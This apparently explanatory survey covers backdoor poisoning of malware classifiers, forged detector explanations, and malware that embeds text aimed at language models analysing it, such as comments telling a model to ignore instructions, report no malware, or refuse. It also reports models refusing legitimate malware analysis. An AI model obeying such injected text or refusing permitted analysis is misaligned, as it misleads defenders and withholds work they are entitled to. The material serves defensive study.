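### Results when every feature is editable

The researchers used EMBER's 600,000 labelled training files, half of them malicious, with 2,351 features each. They attacked LightGBM, which is EMBER's boosted tree classifier, and a neural network with four layers. They then measured how much of the malware that a clean detector had recognised was still recognised once it carried the trigger:

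| Poisoned files | LightGBM, 8 features, independent | LightGBM, 8 features, combined | Neural network, 16 features, independent | Neural network, 16 features, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 (0.5%) | 10.1% | 37.3% | 21.0% | 11.7% |
| 6,000 (1%) | 2.8% | 23.7% | 36.8% | 11.1% |
| 12,000 (2%) | 0.04% | 17.8% | 53.8% | 10.6% |

With 1% poison and an independent 8-feature trigger, LightGBM detected under 3% of the triggered malware. Its accuracy on clean files stayed at about 98.6%, and its false positive rate rose only from 1.12% to 1.16%, so a vendor who tested the new model on ordinary files would not have noticed the backdoor.

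The neural network was harder to attack and needed larger triggers. With the independent strategy, adding more poison weakened the attack. The clean network also misclassified many of the harmless programs as malicious once they had a trigger chosen by this strategy, which could draw a vendor's attention to them before training. The combined strategy avoided this problem almost entirely.

### Results with fewer editable features and less access

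Most of EMBER's features are hashed, meaning that a function scrambles items such as text strings into a fixed number of counts. An attacker can't easily change a file to produce a chosen count. Only 35 features are not hashed, and some of those depend on each other, which left 17 that the researchers could set in real programs. With 1% poison, the attack was much weaker:

| What the attacker can do | Strategy | Target | Triggered malware still recognised |
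|---|---|---|---|
| Edit 17 features, run SHAP on the target | Independent | LightGBM | 55.8% |
| Edit 17 features, run SHAP on the target | Combined | LightGBM | 83.2% |
| Edit 17 features, run SHAP through queries | Independent | LightGBM | 44.6% |
| Edit 17 features, run SHAP on a surrogate | Best for transfer | LightGBM | 54.5% |
| Edit 17 features, run SHAP on a surrogate | Best for transfer | Neural network | 56.8% |
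| Edit 17 features, run SHAP on a surrogate trained on 20% of the data | Combined | LightGBM | About 89% |

The researchers describe the attacker who uses queries as slightly weaker than one who can run SHAP inside the model. The attacker who uses queries appears stronger in the table because the 55.8% comes from a separate set of experiments on defences. Results probably varied between runs, so a difference of ten points may not mean much.

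The attacker in the last row lowered recognition by only 10.8 points. The attack was weak mostly because it combined a stealthy trigger with so few editable features, and less because of the surrogate and the missing data. The combined strategy left 83.2% of malware recognised even when the attacker had full access. This attacker could still lower recognition by about 40 points by raising the poison to 4% of the training set, or 24,000 files.

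They also put the triggers into 100 benign and 100 malicious programs and ran them in a sandbox, an isolated system for observing software. With the LightGBM trigger, 75 of the benign programs still behaved normally, but only 47 of the malicious ones still behaved maliciously. Most of the programs that could not be modified to include the trigger were already larger than the file size it required. At the 55.8% recognition rate, 44.2% of the malware would evade detection. If evasion is unrelated to whether the malware still works, only about a fifth would both work and evade detection (0.47 × 0.442). A malware author who designs a new program around the trigger should do better, since the test used existing programs.

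The attack also worked on other file types. On a collection of 10,000 PDF files, a 30-feature combined trigger at a 1.5% poisoning rate reduced a random forest's recognition to 21.1% on average. Results varied widely at lower poisoning rates, perhaps because the editing tool had bugs and the researchers could use only the files it altered correctly.

For Android, they used DREBIN's data, which has 5,560 malicious apps, 123,453 benign ones and about 545,000 yes-or-no features. They reduced the features to 991, trained a LightGBM surrogate on them and ran SHAP on the surrogate. The trigger only added hardware requirements and permissions to an app's manifest, the file that declares what the app needs. With 2% of the training data poisoned, a linear detector that used all 545,000 features detected 42.9% of the malware carrying the trigger.

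### Triggers chosen without SHAP

In *Sparsity Brings Vulnerabilities*, Tian, Qiu and colleagues (2023) argue that rarity matters more than whether a feature leans benign. Their method, which requires data but no explainer, divides each feature's range into five segments and calculates the share of files outside the fullest one. A low share means that almost all files are in one segment. The method chooses the features with the lowest shares and gives each one a value from its occupied segment with the fewest files.

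They also choose which harmless programs to poison. They prefer the 1% or so that look least like typical benign software to a classifier, because the detector can't easily recognise these from their other features and has to use the trigger. An older method instead picks the benign files closest to the malware that the attacker wants to protect. They tested every trigger with both choices on a neural network trained on EMBER. These are the shares of malware still recognised with a 4-feature trigger and just 30 poisoned files:

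| How the attacker chose the trigger | No poison | 30 files closest to the malware | 30 least typical benign files |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, combined | 43.9% | 74.9% | 55.4% |
| SHAP, independent, undecided values | 100% | 90.3% | 60.4% |
| SHAP, independent, rarest values | 100% | 85.2% | 48.7% |
| Sparse features and values, no SHAP | 100% | 0.8% | 0.2% |

Only the trigger changes within each column, and the trigger chosen without SHAP works far better. This is strong evidence that SHAP is unnecessary against a neural network whose features the attacker can edit freely. The choice of programs may also explain why more poison weakened the earlier attack on a neural network. Tian and colleagues found that adding many typical benign files could weaken a backdoor, and that adding unusual ones had less of this effect.

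The first column also weakens the case for SHAP, because more than half of the malware with the combined trigger evaded an unpoisoned detector. On Android, an unpoisoned detector recognised only 1.1% of malware with a 32-feature combined trigger. The combined strategy selects values that push the verdict towards benign, so its triggers can work as ordinary evasion attacks. The 2021 results don't show how much of the strategy's success came from the backdoor rather than evasion.

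Tian and colleagues repeated the test with 16 features that an attacker can set in real Windows programs, and built the poison from data that the target had not trained on. The sparse triggers still did best against a neural network. But when they moved the attack to LightGBM, none of the triggers worked very well and the sparse ones had no clear advantage. SHAP may therefore still help attackers against boosted trees, which are common in malware detection.

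Yang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Jigsaw Puzzle*, use optimisation instead. They reason that malware authors want to protect their own programs and have little interest in anyone else's. Let *T* be the attacker's malware, *R* all other malware and *B* benign apps. They search for a trigger *m* that minimises

$$\lambda_1\,\ell(T{+}m,\ \text{benign}) + \lambda_2\,\ell(R{+}m,\ \text{malicious}) + \lambda_3\,\ell(B{+}m,\ \text{benign}) + \lambda_4\lVert m\rVert_1$$

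where each $\ell$ is the detector's error if the stated verdict is the one the attacker wants, and the last term keeps the trigger small. The search needs a backdoored detector to measure these errors, but nobody can train one without a trigger. They get around this by alternating between improving the trigger and retraining a local model on it.

They tested this on Android apps from 400 malware families, with poison making up 0.1% of the training data, or about 100 apps. Across ten target families, 74% to 98% of the malware with the trigger evaded the detector, compared with 9% to 66% of other malware with the same trigger. They then built triggers for three families using code from benign apps. These triggers still worked for 79% to 93% of the target malware, despite the side effects of adding real code.

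Attackers can also find important features without SHAP. Researchers attacking network detectors in 2023 chose features with either SHAP or a simple decision tree, which ranks features by how well they separate the classes. In image recognition, *Checkerboard* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) calculates a trigger from a formula, without any data or surrogate. Poisoning 20 training images gave a 95.7% success rate on a standard dataset. This method doesn't carry over directly to malware, whose features are harder to set than pixels. *A Set of Generalized Components to Achieve Effective Poison-only Clean-label Backdoor Attacks* (2025) cites a paper on strengthening clean-label attacks against malware classifiers, *Not All Benignware Are Alike* (Wang and colleagues, 2025).

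In every SHAP-guided attack here, the attacker computed the explanations on the target or a surrogate. A product's alerts would be a poor substitute because the attacker needs attributions totaled over many files, including benign ones, and a customer would usually see only a few reasons for each flagged file. The attacks on malware detectors all assume that the attacker knows the detector's features, which alerts could partly reveal, but no one in these studies tried to build a trigger from exposed explanations.

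### Filtering the training data

*Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* includes tests of three ways to remove poison before training. All three look only at the 32 most important features. Clustering looks for dense groups of similar files. Spectral signatures find the direction in which the benign files vary most and discard the 15% with the most extreme positions along it. An isolation forest looks for files that a few random splits can separate from the rest. Against LightGBM, with 17 editable features and 6,000 poisoned files, the results were:

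| Defence | Independent trigger: malware recognised | Poison removed | Combined trigger: malware recognised | Poison removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.8% | 0 | 83.2% | 0 |
| Clustering | 70.6% | 3,372 | 84.3% | 1,607 |
| Spectral signatures | 66.8% | 961 | 79.3% | 328 |
| Isolation forest | 99.2% | 6,000 | 83.7% | 204 |

The isolation forest removed all of the independent strategy's poison, but it also removed 11,480 clean benign files. It barely affected the combined strategy, which was already weak in this setting. An attacker therefore had to choose between a trigger that a filter could remove and one that helped only a sixth of the malware evade detection. If attackers could edit more features, the combined strategy would be a much more serious threat.

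*Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments* (Severi, Kratkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) presents a filter that needs no clean reference data. It clusters the files labelled benign, using only the few features that best separate the classes in a decision tree. Poisoned files share the trigger's values, so they should end up together in small clusters. The defender assumes that the largest cluster is clean, trains a model on it and all the malware, and measures the model's error on the other clusters. The defender then adds the clusters with the lowest error to the training data, retrains and repeats. Clusters that still look unusual at the end are suspect.

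They tested this on a tenth of EMBER with LightGBM. Without a defence, independent triggers let through 25% to 99% of malware, depending on the amount of poison. Discarding suspect clusters reduced this to between 6% and 7%, and the success rate of combined triggers to below 2%. The classifier then flagged about 2% of benign files as malicious, compared with 1.1% for a clean LightGBM trained on all of EMBER, although the smaller training set may account for part of the difference. Vendors care a lot about false positives, so the researchers also tried keeping the suspect files and overwriting their most important features with values from clean ones. This did poorly on malware, and in one test the attack's success rate rose from 4% to 20%.

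An attacker who knows about this filter could include some unimportant features in the trigger so that the poisoned samples no longer cluster. Severi and colleagues expect this would also weaken the attack. But Tian and colleagues' triggers already use sparse features rather than important ones, so the filter might miss them. The 2024 experiments did not include those triggers.

Defenders can also remove the rare values that make triggers easy to learn. Tian and colleagues merged sparsely populated parts of each EMBER feature's range with neighbouring parts until each contained at least 8% of the files. The neural network's accuracy stayed at about 99.2%, while its false positive rate rose from 0.48% to 0.74%. Thirty poisoned files had defeated the original network almost completely, but after the change an attacker needed more than 2,000 to reduce recognition to about 41%. The improvement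 on Android was modest because yes-or-no features have no range to compress, so the defender can only drop rare ones.

### Inspecting and repairing a trained detector

A vendor can also check the finished model. MNTD, a method from research on image and text models, trains thousands of small models, half of them with random backdoors, and then trains another classifier to distinguish the two groups. Yang and colleagues used it to look for backdoors in models trained on EMBER. They measured the probability that it rates a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, which would be 0.5 for guessing. The probability was 0.919 for the combined SHAP strategy and at most 0.557 for their own attack on Android detectors.

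The gap between these two figures exaggerates the benefit of replacing SHAP with optimisation. The models came from different datasets, and the SHAP attack used 4% poison while theirs used 0.1% to 0.2%. They also tested a simple backdoor on the Android data that protected all malware, and MNTD scored 0.960 against it. This suggests that a backdoor that protects only one family is much harder to detect, although the smaller amount of poison may explain some of the difference. In a 2025 talk, Nguyen says defenders also struggle because they know neither the trigger nor the family the attacker wants to protect.

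In *PBP*, Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2024) try to repair a neural network without knowing either. They noticed that a trigger shifts the activity of certain neurons in a backdoored network. The defender first trains a new network on a small set of clean files, while forcing the averages and variances in its layers to match those of the suspect network. The defender suspects the parameters that this training changes most. The defender then adds noise to the original network and fine-tunes it on the clean files, reversing the updates to the suspect parameters in every other step.

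This reduced the combined SHAP strategy's success rate on EMBER from about 99% to between 15% and 18%, while five other fine-tuning methods left it at 99% or more. The method came close to the "almost 0%" claimed in the abstract only in some of the tests against Jigsaw Puzzle. Accuracy on clean EMBER files also fell from 99% to 96.5%, so the network made more than three times as many errors. A vendor that still has the training data might well prefer to filter it and retrain. The method needs a neural network with the right kind of layers, so it can't repair LightGBM.

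The attack's remaining success on EMBER hardly changed as the poison increased from 0.5% to 5% of the training data, possibly because some of that success was ordinary evasion. A combined trigger contains values that make a file look benign, and the detector would still respond to them if the backdoor were removed.

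## Misleading the explainer along with the detector

A backdoor can get malware past a detector, but the explanation may still reveal the attack. Noppel (2026), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Adversarial Environments*, put an ordinary backdoor into image classifiers and ran GradCAM, an explainer that highlights the parts of an image that most influenced the classifier's output. With the threshold set at half the maximum relevance, GradCAM highlighted 95% of the trigger's pixels. An attacker who expects someone to read the explanation therefore has a reason to forge it too. Attacks designed to control the explanation are called explanation-aware attacks.

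The attackers in earlier sections used explanations as a source of information. In an explanation-aware attack, the attacker manipulates the explanation to mislead the person reading it. The attacker may never see what the product displays, but has to know or guess which explainer it uses.

### What the attacker changes and why

*SoK: Explainable Machine Learning in Adversarial Environments* (Noppel and Wressnegger, 2024) sorts these attacks by what the attacker changes: the input, the model, or the whole system that produces verdicts and explanations. Noppel's dissertation adds the training data. An attacker who controls the whole system can make it output anything, but may not control the data the vendor trained on.

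An attacker who changes the model also has to get the customer to accept it. The customer will probably test it, so it needs to be about as accurate as an unaltered model or, more strictly, give the same verdicts.

The attacks also differ in aim:

| Aim | Verdict on the malware | Reasons shown | What the attacker hopes for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the verdict, change the reasons | Malicious | Trivial or irrelevant ones | The analyst dismisses the alert as a false alarm |
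| Change the verdict, keep the reasons | Benign | Those for the unaltered file | Nothing in the explanation points to the trigger |
| Change both (a dual attack) | Benign | Ones the attacker chose | The benign verdict looks well founded |

Changing the verdict while keeping the explanation makes more sense for images than for malware. A heat map that highlights a dog's head looks normal whatever the verdict, but "packed, no valid signature" is an odd reason to call a program benign. If the product shows exact SHAP values, the attack may be impossible. The toy file's attributions sum to 3.7, but with an average score of −0.6, a benign verdict needs a sum of 0.6 or less, so the attributions have to change. A product that lists only the names of the top features gives the attacker more freedom.

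Attackers who change the explanation may want the same one for every input, or any explanation far from the true one. They may also want an explanation that depends on the input, such as the true one with the trigger left out. Noppel and Wressnegger call this last aim semi-targeted.

### One objective for verdict and reasons

The attacker can pursue both goals by minimising a single quantity:

$$(1-\lambda)\,\ell\bigl(f(x),\,y\bigr) + \lambda\, d\bigl(h(x),\,r\bigr)$$

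Here $f(x)$ is the model's output and $y$ is the verdict the attacker wants, so $\ell$ measures how far the model is from giving that verdict. The explainer's output is $h(x)$, the explanation the attacker wants is $r$, and $d$ is the distance between them. The weight $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the explanation counts. When $\lambda$ is 0, the attack is an ordinary attack on the verdict.

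To manipulate an input, the attacker holds the model fixed and searches for a better $x$. To manipulate a model, they adjust its parameters to optimize the objective summed over many training samples. For clean samples, $y$ is the correct label and $r$ is the original model's explanation, so that the altered model behaves normally in tests. For samples with the trigger, the attacker chooses $y$ and $r$.

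Noppel minimises this objective by gradient descent, which requires the derivative of the explanation. When the explanation is itself a gradient, this means taking a second derivative. Many networks use units that are linear on either side of zero, so their second derivative is zero and descent has no gradient to follow. Noppel replaces these units with smooth approximations during the attack and restores them afterwards. An attacker would need another method for boosted trees, which are not differentiable.

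In the image experiments, a model altered to fool one explainer usually did not fool another, although the effect carried over somewhat between two closely related methods. Adding a distance term for each of three explainers fooled all three at once.

Developers use almost the same objective for honest purposes. In explanation-guided learning, they penalise a model for relying on the wrong features, with $r$ marking the features that a person considers relevant. Noppel asks whether these models stop using the unwanted features or whether those features only stop appearing in the explanations. For example, if a designer trained the botnet detector that relied on each flow's start time until that feature's attribution fell to zero, the detector might still use the start time. Deleting the feature would prevent this.

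### How the reasons can change while the verdicts stay the same

An attacker may be able to mislead the explainer as well as the detector for two reasons. An explanation can have thousands of numbers, while a verdict is a single yes or no. The explainer also works separately from the model and only approximates what it does.

Suppose a dishonest supplier replaces the toy detector with one that works out the original verdict and then assigns one of four scores:

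| Original verdict | No version information | Has version information |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 10 | 0.1 |
| Benign | −0.1 | −10 |

Scores above 0 still mean malicious, and the replacement gives the same verdict as the original on all 32 possible programs. But SHAP's attribution for the file's missing version information rises from 0.2, the smallest of the five, to 5.1, the largest. The missing signature, which used to rank first, gets 2.2. An analyst would conclude the detector flagged the file mostly for lacking a product name. A customer who compared only verdicts could not notice the swap, but one who compared scores would see 10 instead of the original 3.1.

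SHAP's explanation is accurate, since version information has a large effect on the replacement's score. But version information hardly affects the verdict, which is what the analyst wants explained. Noppel and two colleagues exploited the same gap between score and verdict against both LIME and SHAP, which explain scores, while customers usually test verdicts. They also did this by poisoning the training data alone, adding altered samples like those LIME generates, with labels to match. They tested the attacks on images and criminal-justice records.

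Poisoning is much harder against explainers that use gradients. In a master's thesis that Noppel supervised, the attacker had to alter every training batch separately, and even a different graphics card or batch order made the attack fail.

Explanations are much harder to forge when the detector is linear. The verdicts on the 32 toy programs determine the order of the five weights, so no linear replacement with the same verdicts could have changed the ranking. Altering the input doesn't help either, because each attribution in a linear model depends only on its own feature. The attacker can't remove "packed" from the list of reasons without unpacking the program. Forged explanations are mainly a risk with complex models, whose users also most need an explainer.

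### The first attacks

Two papers from 2020 introduced attacks that later researchers built on. In *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire*, Zhang and colleagues altered individual images so that the attacker could choose both the class the classifier gave and the explanation the explainer showed. The attacker does not change the model but has to solve a new optimisation problem for every input. Noppel found that this type of attack took about 90 seconds for ten images on an ordinary graphics card.

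Slack and colleagues instead manipulated the whole system, in an attack on LIME and SHAP that Noppel describes as scaffolding. The system sends real inputs to one model and the explainer's artificial inputs to another. This can work because many of the altered copies that LIME creates contain combinations of values that no real input has, which makes them recognisable. The explainer then describes the second model, while the first makes all the decisions on real inputs.

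Slack and colleagues wanted to show that a company could hide a biased model behind innocent-looking explanations. The attacker there runs the system, so the equivalent attacker in security is a dishonest supplier rather than a malware author. A supplier might use this method to hide that its detector relied on something embarrassing, such as a rival's list of known malware.

Kuppa and Le-Khac (2020) applied explanation-aware attacks to security data. Noppel and Wressnegger classify this work as input manipulation against explainers that use the model's internals. They identify two aims, changing only the explanation and changing both the explanation and the prediction.

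### A forged explanation for Android malware

Noppel's own test on security data used a dual attack. He trained a small neural network on features from DREBIN, using 129,728 Android apps, about a tenth of them malicious. The training apps were from 2014 and the test apps from 2015 and 2016. Without the attack, the network was a mediocre detector: it caught 70% of the malware in the test set, and 66% of the apps it flagged were malicious.

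The attacker controls the training process. They might sell or publish the finished model, run a training service, or break into a company and swap the model in use. A vendor that trains its own detector on its own machines is exposed only to the break-in.

The trigger is a set of ten web addresses that were rare in the training data. DREBIN reads addresses from an app without running it and doesn't check whether they exist, so an attacker can add them without affecting what the app does. For the forged explanation, Noppel chose the ten features most common in benign apps. He then fine-tuned the network for five passes over the data with λ at 0.8, and repeated the whole attack ten times:

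| | Honest network | Altered network |
|---|---|---|
| Malware caught, no trigger | 70.0% | 81.0% |
| Flagged apps that are malicious, no trigger | 65.9% | 57.4% |
| Malware caught, with trigger | 70.2% | 0.0% |
| Top ten reasons that match the honest network's, no trigger | – | 88.3% |
| Top ten reasons that match the forged list, with trigger | – | 99.9% |

The backdoored network classified every malicious app with the trigger as benign and gave the forged explanation for practically all of them. The clean network detected as much malware with the trigger as without it, so the addresses had no effect without the backdoor. Some of the SHAP-guided triggers in the last section, by contrast, let malware evade even clean detectors.

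A customer who tracked false alarms might notice the alteration, even though the network's F1 score, which combines the first two rows of the table, barely moved, from 0.679 to 0.672. For every 1,000 malicious apps in the test data, the unaltered network would raise about 360 false alarms and the altered one about 600. (Noppel writes that the altered models lean towards benign verdicts, but on apps without the trigger these figures suggest the opposite.) However, the figures varied a good deal between the ten runs, and a real attacker would release only the best model.

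For one malicious app, Noppel prints the ten reasons that the altered network's explainer gave with and without the trigger. In plain words, they are:

| Rank | Without the trigger | With the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Permission to draw over other apps | Permission to view network status |
| 2 | Reacts when an app is removed | Looks up package information |
| 3 | Creates shortcuts | Prints error traces |
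| 4 | Has a screen with "coverscreen" in its name | Reads or writes external storage |
| 5 | Reads the phone's cell location | Uses Base64 encoding |
| 6 | Permission to read the phone's state | Requests a system service |
| 7 | Prints error traces | Permission to use the internet |
| 8 | Requests a system service | Checks for an active network |
| 9 | Runs external commands | Appears in the app launcher |
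| 10 | Permission to view network status | Has a main entry point |

An analyst could learn a lot from the left-hand list, which fits an app that covers the screen with advertisements and tracks its user. The right-hand list would fit almost any app. Three reasons appear in both lists, but they are the least informative ones in the left-hand list.

One weakness of the attack, which the success rates don't reflect, is that every app with the trigger gets the same ten features as its explanation, whatever the app does. An analyst who looked at several of these explanations might become suspicious, although the features are so common that many genuine explanations could look similar.

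It is also unclear who would read the forged list. Analysts mostly look at alerts, and a file with a benign verdict doesn't raise one. The forged reasons would matter if someone audited benign verdicts or if software checked the explanations automatically. Noppel used the same technique on images to get past SentiNet and Februus, two defences that run such automatic checks. For a human analyst, the more worrying attack is probably one that leaves the verdict at "malicious" but makes the reasons look trivial. Noppel tested that attack on images but not on the Android detector.

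### Forging the verdict and the reasons separately

The Android attacker has to choose the forged explanation while training the model. Noppel's composite attack lets the attacker choose it after training, with a different one for each input if they want. The attacker first poisons 1% of the training data to create an ordinary backdoor, without controlling the training itself. They then add the trigger to an input, which controls the verdict, and adjust the rest of that input until the explainer shows what they want.

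Noppel compared this with the other attacks on a standard set of small images. In one test the attacker wanted GradCAM to show a square. In the other they wanted it to show what an honest model would have shown for the unaltered image. The distances are mean squared errors, so lower is better for the attacker:

| Attack | Chosen class, square | Distance from square | Chosen class, honest reasons | Distance from honest reasons |
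|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger only, no forging | 99.6% | 0.283 | 99.6% | 0.124 |
| Zhang and colleagues' attack from 2020 | 95.3% | 0.079 | 31.0% | 0.005 |
| Forged explanation trained into the model | 100% | 0.047 | 100% | 0.015 |
| Composite attack | 100% | 0.073 | 100% | 0.001 |

The composite attack was best at producing honest-looking explanations, which would be the most useful for an attacker who wants to avoid attention. The attack without a trigger did poorly in that test because small changes to the image had to control both the class and the explanation.

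Forging the explanation still required full access to the model. When Noppel tried the altered images on other models with the same backdoor, the trigger worked at least 99.8% of the time, but the explanations were no closer to the target than they would have been without the attempted forgery. An attacker who poisons a vendor's data and never sees the finished detector would evade detection but fail to forge the explanation.

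The forging was also least accurate in the part of the image that the attacker could not change. Noppel divided each image into quarters and left one untouched. GradCAM's distance from the target was 0.137 in that quarter and around 0.10 in the others. This could matter for malware, where the attacker often cannot change features that the program needs. Those features might keep attributions closer to their true ones, but malware features have no spatial layout, so the result may not transfer.

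### An attack that uses exposed explanations

The attackers so far computed explanations on a model they had. *EXIAA* (Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo, 2025) describes an attacker who needs only the predictions and explanations that a service returns. The attacker aims to change the explanation of an image without changing the predicted class or visibly altering the image.

The attacker first finds the class the model ranks second, for example "cat" for a picture of a dog. They take the picture that the model classifies as a cat with the highest confidence, get the explanation for that classification, and pick the pixels with the highest attributions. They then blend those pixels faintly into the picture of the dog, without any search or repeated adjustment.

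Pesce and colleagues tested this on two networks and compared it with adding random noise. They measured the total change in the attributions as a share of the original total, which can exceed 100%. With a blend of 9% and a version of SHAP for neural networks, the results were:

| Share of top pixels blended in | Older network (ResNet-18), attack | Older network, noise | Newer network (ViT-B16), attack | Newer network, noise |
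|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 22.9% | 27.1% | 60.8% | 30.8% |
| 10% | 63.0% | 59.8% | 130.6% | 73.6% |
| 40% | 91.1% | 77.2% | 164.1% | 98.7% |

The model's confidence in the original class moved by about 7 percentage points or less in all of these tests. The attack was clearly better than noise on the newer network. On the older one, it was barely better at 10% and worse at 1%, so most of the effect there came from how unstable the explanations already were. The attacker can disrupt the explanation but can't choose what it will show instead, so the result could look like nonsense rather than a convincing false reason.

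A vendor could hinder this attacker by exposing less, for example by giving only three reasons in words. The attacker needs a full set of attributions to pick the top pixels. This would not hinder an attacker with a good surrogate model.

The method has no obvious equivalent for malware. A detector has only two classes, so the second most likely class for a malicious file is "benign". Adding the features that most strongly mark another file as benign is an evasion attack and would tend to change the verdict, which this attacker wants to keep.

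### What a robust explanation would be

Defenders would like a guarantee that attackers can't manipulate an explanation, but researchers have used the word "robust" for different guarantees. Noppel and Wressnegger arranged these in a hierarchy, with arrows from stricter guarantees to the weaker ones they imply. Some pairs have no arrow. Take these two, where $F$ is the verdict, δ is a limit on the distance between inputs and ε is a limit on the distance between explanations:

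- Same verdict, same reasons: if $F(x) = F(x')$, then $h(x) = h(x')$.
- Similar inputs, similar reasons: if $d(x, x') \leq \delta$, then $d(h(x), h(x')) \leq \varepsilon$.

The first guarantee sounds stricter, and Noppel considers it too strict to be useful. A product can meet it by printing one fixed sentence for every malicious file and another for every benign one. Yet it doesn't imply the second guarantee. In the toy detector, an unsigned program that only writes to the startup folder scores 0.1, which is malicious. Adding version information lowers the score to −0.3, which is benign. The two programs differ only in that information, but they get different sentences.

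The guarantee a defender needs depends on what the attacker wants to change. If the attacker changes the explanation but keeps the verdict, it is enough to guarantee that similar inputs with the same verdict get similar explanations. A dual attacker changes both, so the guarantee must also cover similar inputs with different verdicts. But this broader guarantee helps an attacker who wants to change the verdict and keep the explanation, because it ensures that the explanation will hardly change. Noppel concludes that the requirements for different attackers can conflict, and a defender who doesn't know which attacker to expect may have no guarantee that covers them all.

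Guarantees of the second type can also be empty for malware. Two different programs in the toy detector's feature space differ in at least one yes-or-no feature, so they are at least 1 apart. With δ set to 0.5, no program has any neighbours, so every explainer passes. Noppel and Wressnegger note that two of the relations in their hierarchy may fail for discrete features, because the proofs need a path of small steps between any two inputs.

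### From images to malware, and from metrics to analysts

How far the image results apply to security depends on what the attacker changes. Attacks that manipulate the model seem to carry over well. The Android attack succeeded completely on yes-or-no features, with a trigger that an attacker could add to a real app. Because the model is trained to respond to the trigger, the malware only has to contain it.

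Attacks that forge the explanation by adjusting the input are much more doubtful. On images they spread tiny changes over many pixels, but a feature that is either present or absent can't change by a tiny amount. Side effects on other features could also disturb the forged explanation, even if the attacker still got the intended verdict. Noppel writes that constrained features may make these attacks difficult, and he tested the composite attack only on images. He expects his methods to generalise to other kinds of data with slight adaptation, but the 2020 study by Kuppa and Le-Khac is the only example of input manipulation on security data mentioned here.

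The experiments also measured success without asking any analysts. Noppel compared lists of ten features because he thought an analyst could easily examine that many, and Pesce and colleagues added up differences between attributions. A large change in these measures may not change an analyst's decision, while replacing one telling reason could make them dismiss an alert. Noppel calls for user studies of how forged explanations deceive analysts and which explanations people regard as similar. For security products, such a study could give two groups of analysts the same queue of alerts, one with true reasons and the other with forged ones, and count how many real attacks each group dismissed.

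## Malware that addresses the language model analysing it

Some security products now use a large language model to analyse files. A program extracts text strings, imported functions and other details from a file, and the model reads them and writes a verdict and the reasons for it. A malware author can try to influence this model just by putting text in the file, whereas forging an explanation for an ordinary detector usually requires access to the model or control over its training.

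### One input for instructions and evidence

Suppose the toy file's author adds a sentence claiming that the program is harmless and properly signed. The toy detector has no feature for that sentence and relies on an actual signature check, so the score stays at 3.1. But a language model receives the vendor's instructions and the file's contents through the same input, with no reliable boundary between them. It may follow a sentence in the file as if the vendor had written it, or treat the claim about the signature as fact. Researchers call this indirect prompt injection.

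SHAP calculates how each feature affected a score that the detector has already produced, whereas a language model writes its reasons in the same response as its verdict. Choi (2026) points out in *MARS* that a plausible rationale doesn't have to reflect how the model reached its decision. If text in the file has influenced the verdict, it may have influenced the reasons too, so an analyst can't rely on the reasons to reveal the problem.

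An attacker can hope for three different outcomes:

| Outcome | What the analyst receives | When it helps the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | No analysis | The product treats the file as clean or leaves it waiting |
| Wrong verdict | "Benign", or a lower severity | No other check catches the file |
| False account | A wrong description of what the file does | Someone relies on it when deciding how to respond |

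These outcomes can occur separately. A model can correctly call a file malicious but misdescribe it, and a refusal isn't a verdict at all.

### Cases found in the wild

In early June 2025, someone in the Netherlands anonymously uploaded a program called Skynet to VirusTotal. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes text in the program that told any model reading the code to abandon its instructions and report that it had found no malware. The program looked like a prototype, since it set up resources it never used and only printed the data it collected. Check Point's researchers tested the code on two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4.1, and both continued with the analysis. According to TechRadar's *This new malware has developed a spooky way to tell AI-based detection*, the analysis system also reported the attempted injection. The test was very small, but Check Point Research did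 not report any product that the text had fooled.

ESET's *GuardBreaker* (2026) describes an attempt to cause a refusal instead. UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned group, used a script against a target in Ukraine to install MATCHBOIL, a program that delivers further malware. The script contained a comment that had no effect when it ran but posed as a request for help with a nuclear weapon. ESET concluded that the group expected its target to use AI in its defences, and wanted to trigger a model's safety rules so that the model would stop before reaching the malicious code. BugsToday's *Russian Malware Is Trying to Attack Your AI Security Analyst* (2026) notes that public reporting doesn't name any model or product that the comment defeated, so the case is good evidence that attackers are trying this technique, but not that it works.

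*Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026), written for the security company Cisco Talos, is the broadest survey, covering 84 samples from four malware families collected between January 2025 and July 2026. The first family, FRUITSHELL, is a script that gives an attacker remote control of a computer. It includes a comment with an instruction for language models not to analyse the script and a description of the script as a harmless mathematical program. The comment therefore contains a false account as well as a request for a wrong verdict. Over the next 15 months, Talos found the same comment, word for word, in nine other scripts from at least four separate actors.

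The copying shows that the technique is easy to reuse, although people may copy a trick without knowing whether it works. The best techniques produced an outcome that favoured the attacker in about 35% of test runs. That outcome could be a refusal or a benign verdict, so the figure isn't comparable with the evasion rates in earlier sections. It also doesn't establish that any product missed one of these samples in use.

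### What makes a model refuse

*Acoda* (2026) proposes using risky-looking text to protect code from analysis by language models. In a pilot test, researchers added such text to ten code samples and asked two small, older open models to analyse each sample three times. Each model refused at least once, but in fewer than half of its 30 responses. The text also told the models not to analyse the code, so the test can't separate the effect of the risky-looking content from that of the instruction.

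Guzmán Lorenzo (2026), in *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation*, tested a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, on harmless JavaScript. Text that never ran, including references to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, had no effect in any of seven tests. The model identified it as dead code or an attempted injection. The tests were exploratory, with one run each, but they are the closest controlled evidence on the method behind GuardBreaker. They suggest the method would do poorly against this model.

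Functions that behaved like real malware were more effective. When they were readable, the model refused to help in all three runs. The model also refused in all five runs on code without malware when the prompt presented the task as security work. That count may be too high, because Guzmán Lorenzo identified refusals by searching for words such as "malware" and "compromised", which could also appear in an ordinary answer to a security question. However, a manual check of ten runs across several conditions agreed with the word search.

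OffSeq's *The safety penalty* summarises a Talos analysis that describes cloud-hosted models blocking legitimate malware analysis and delaying incident response. Malware may therefore cause refusals without any added text, so a product that lets refused files through is unsafe even if no attacker has tried to exploit it.

### How often the verdict changes

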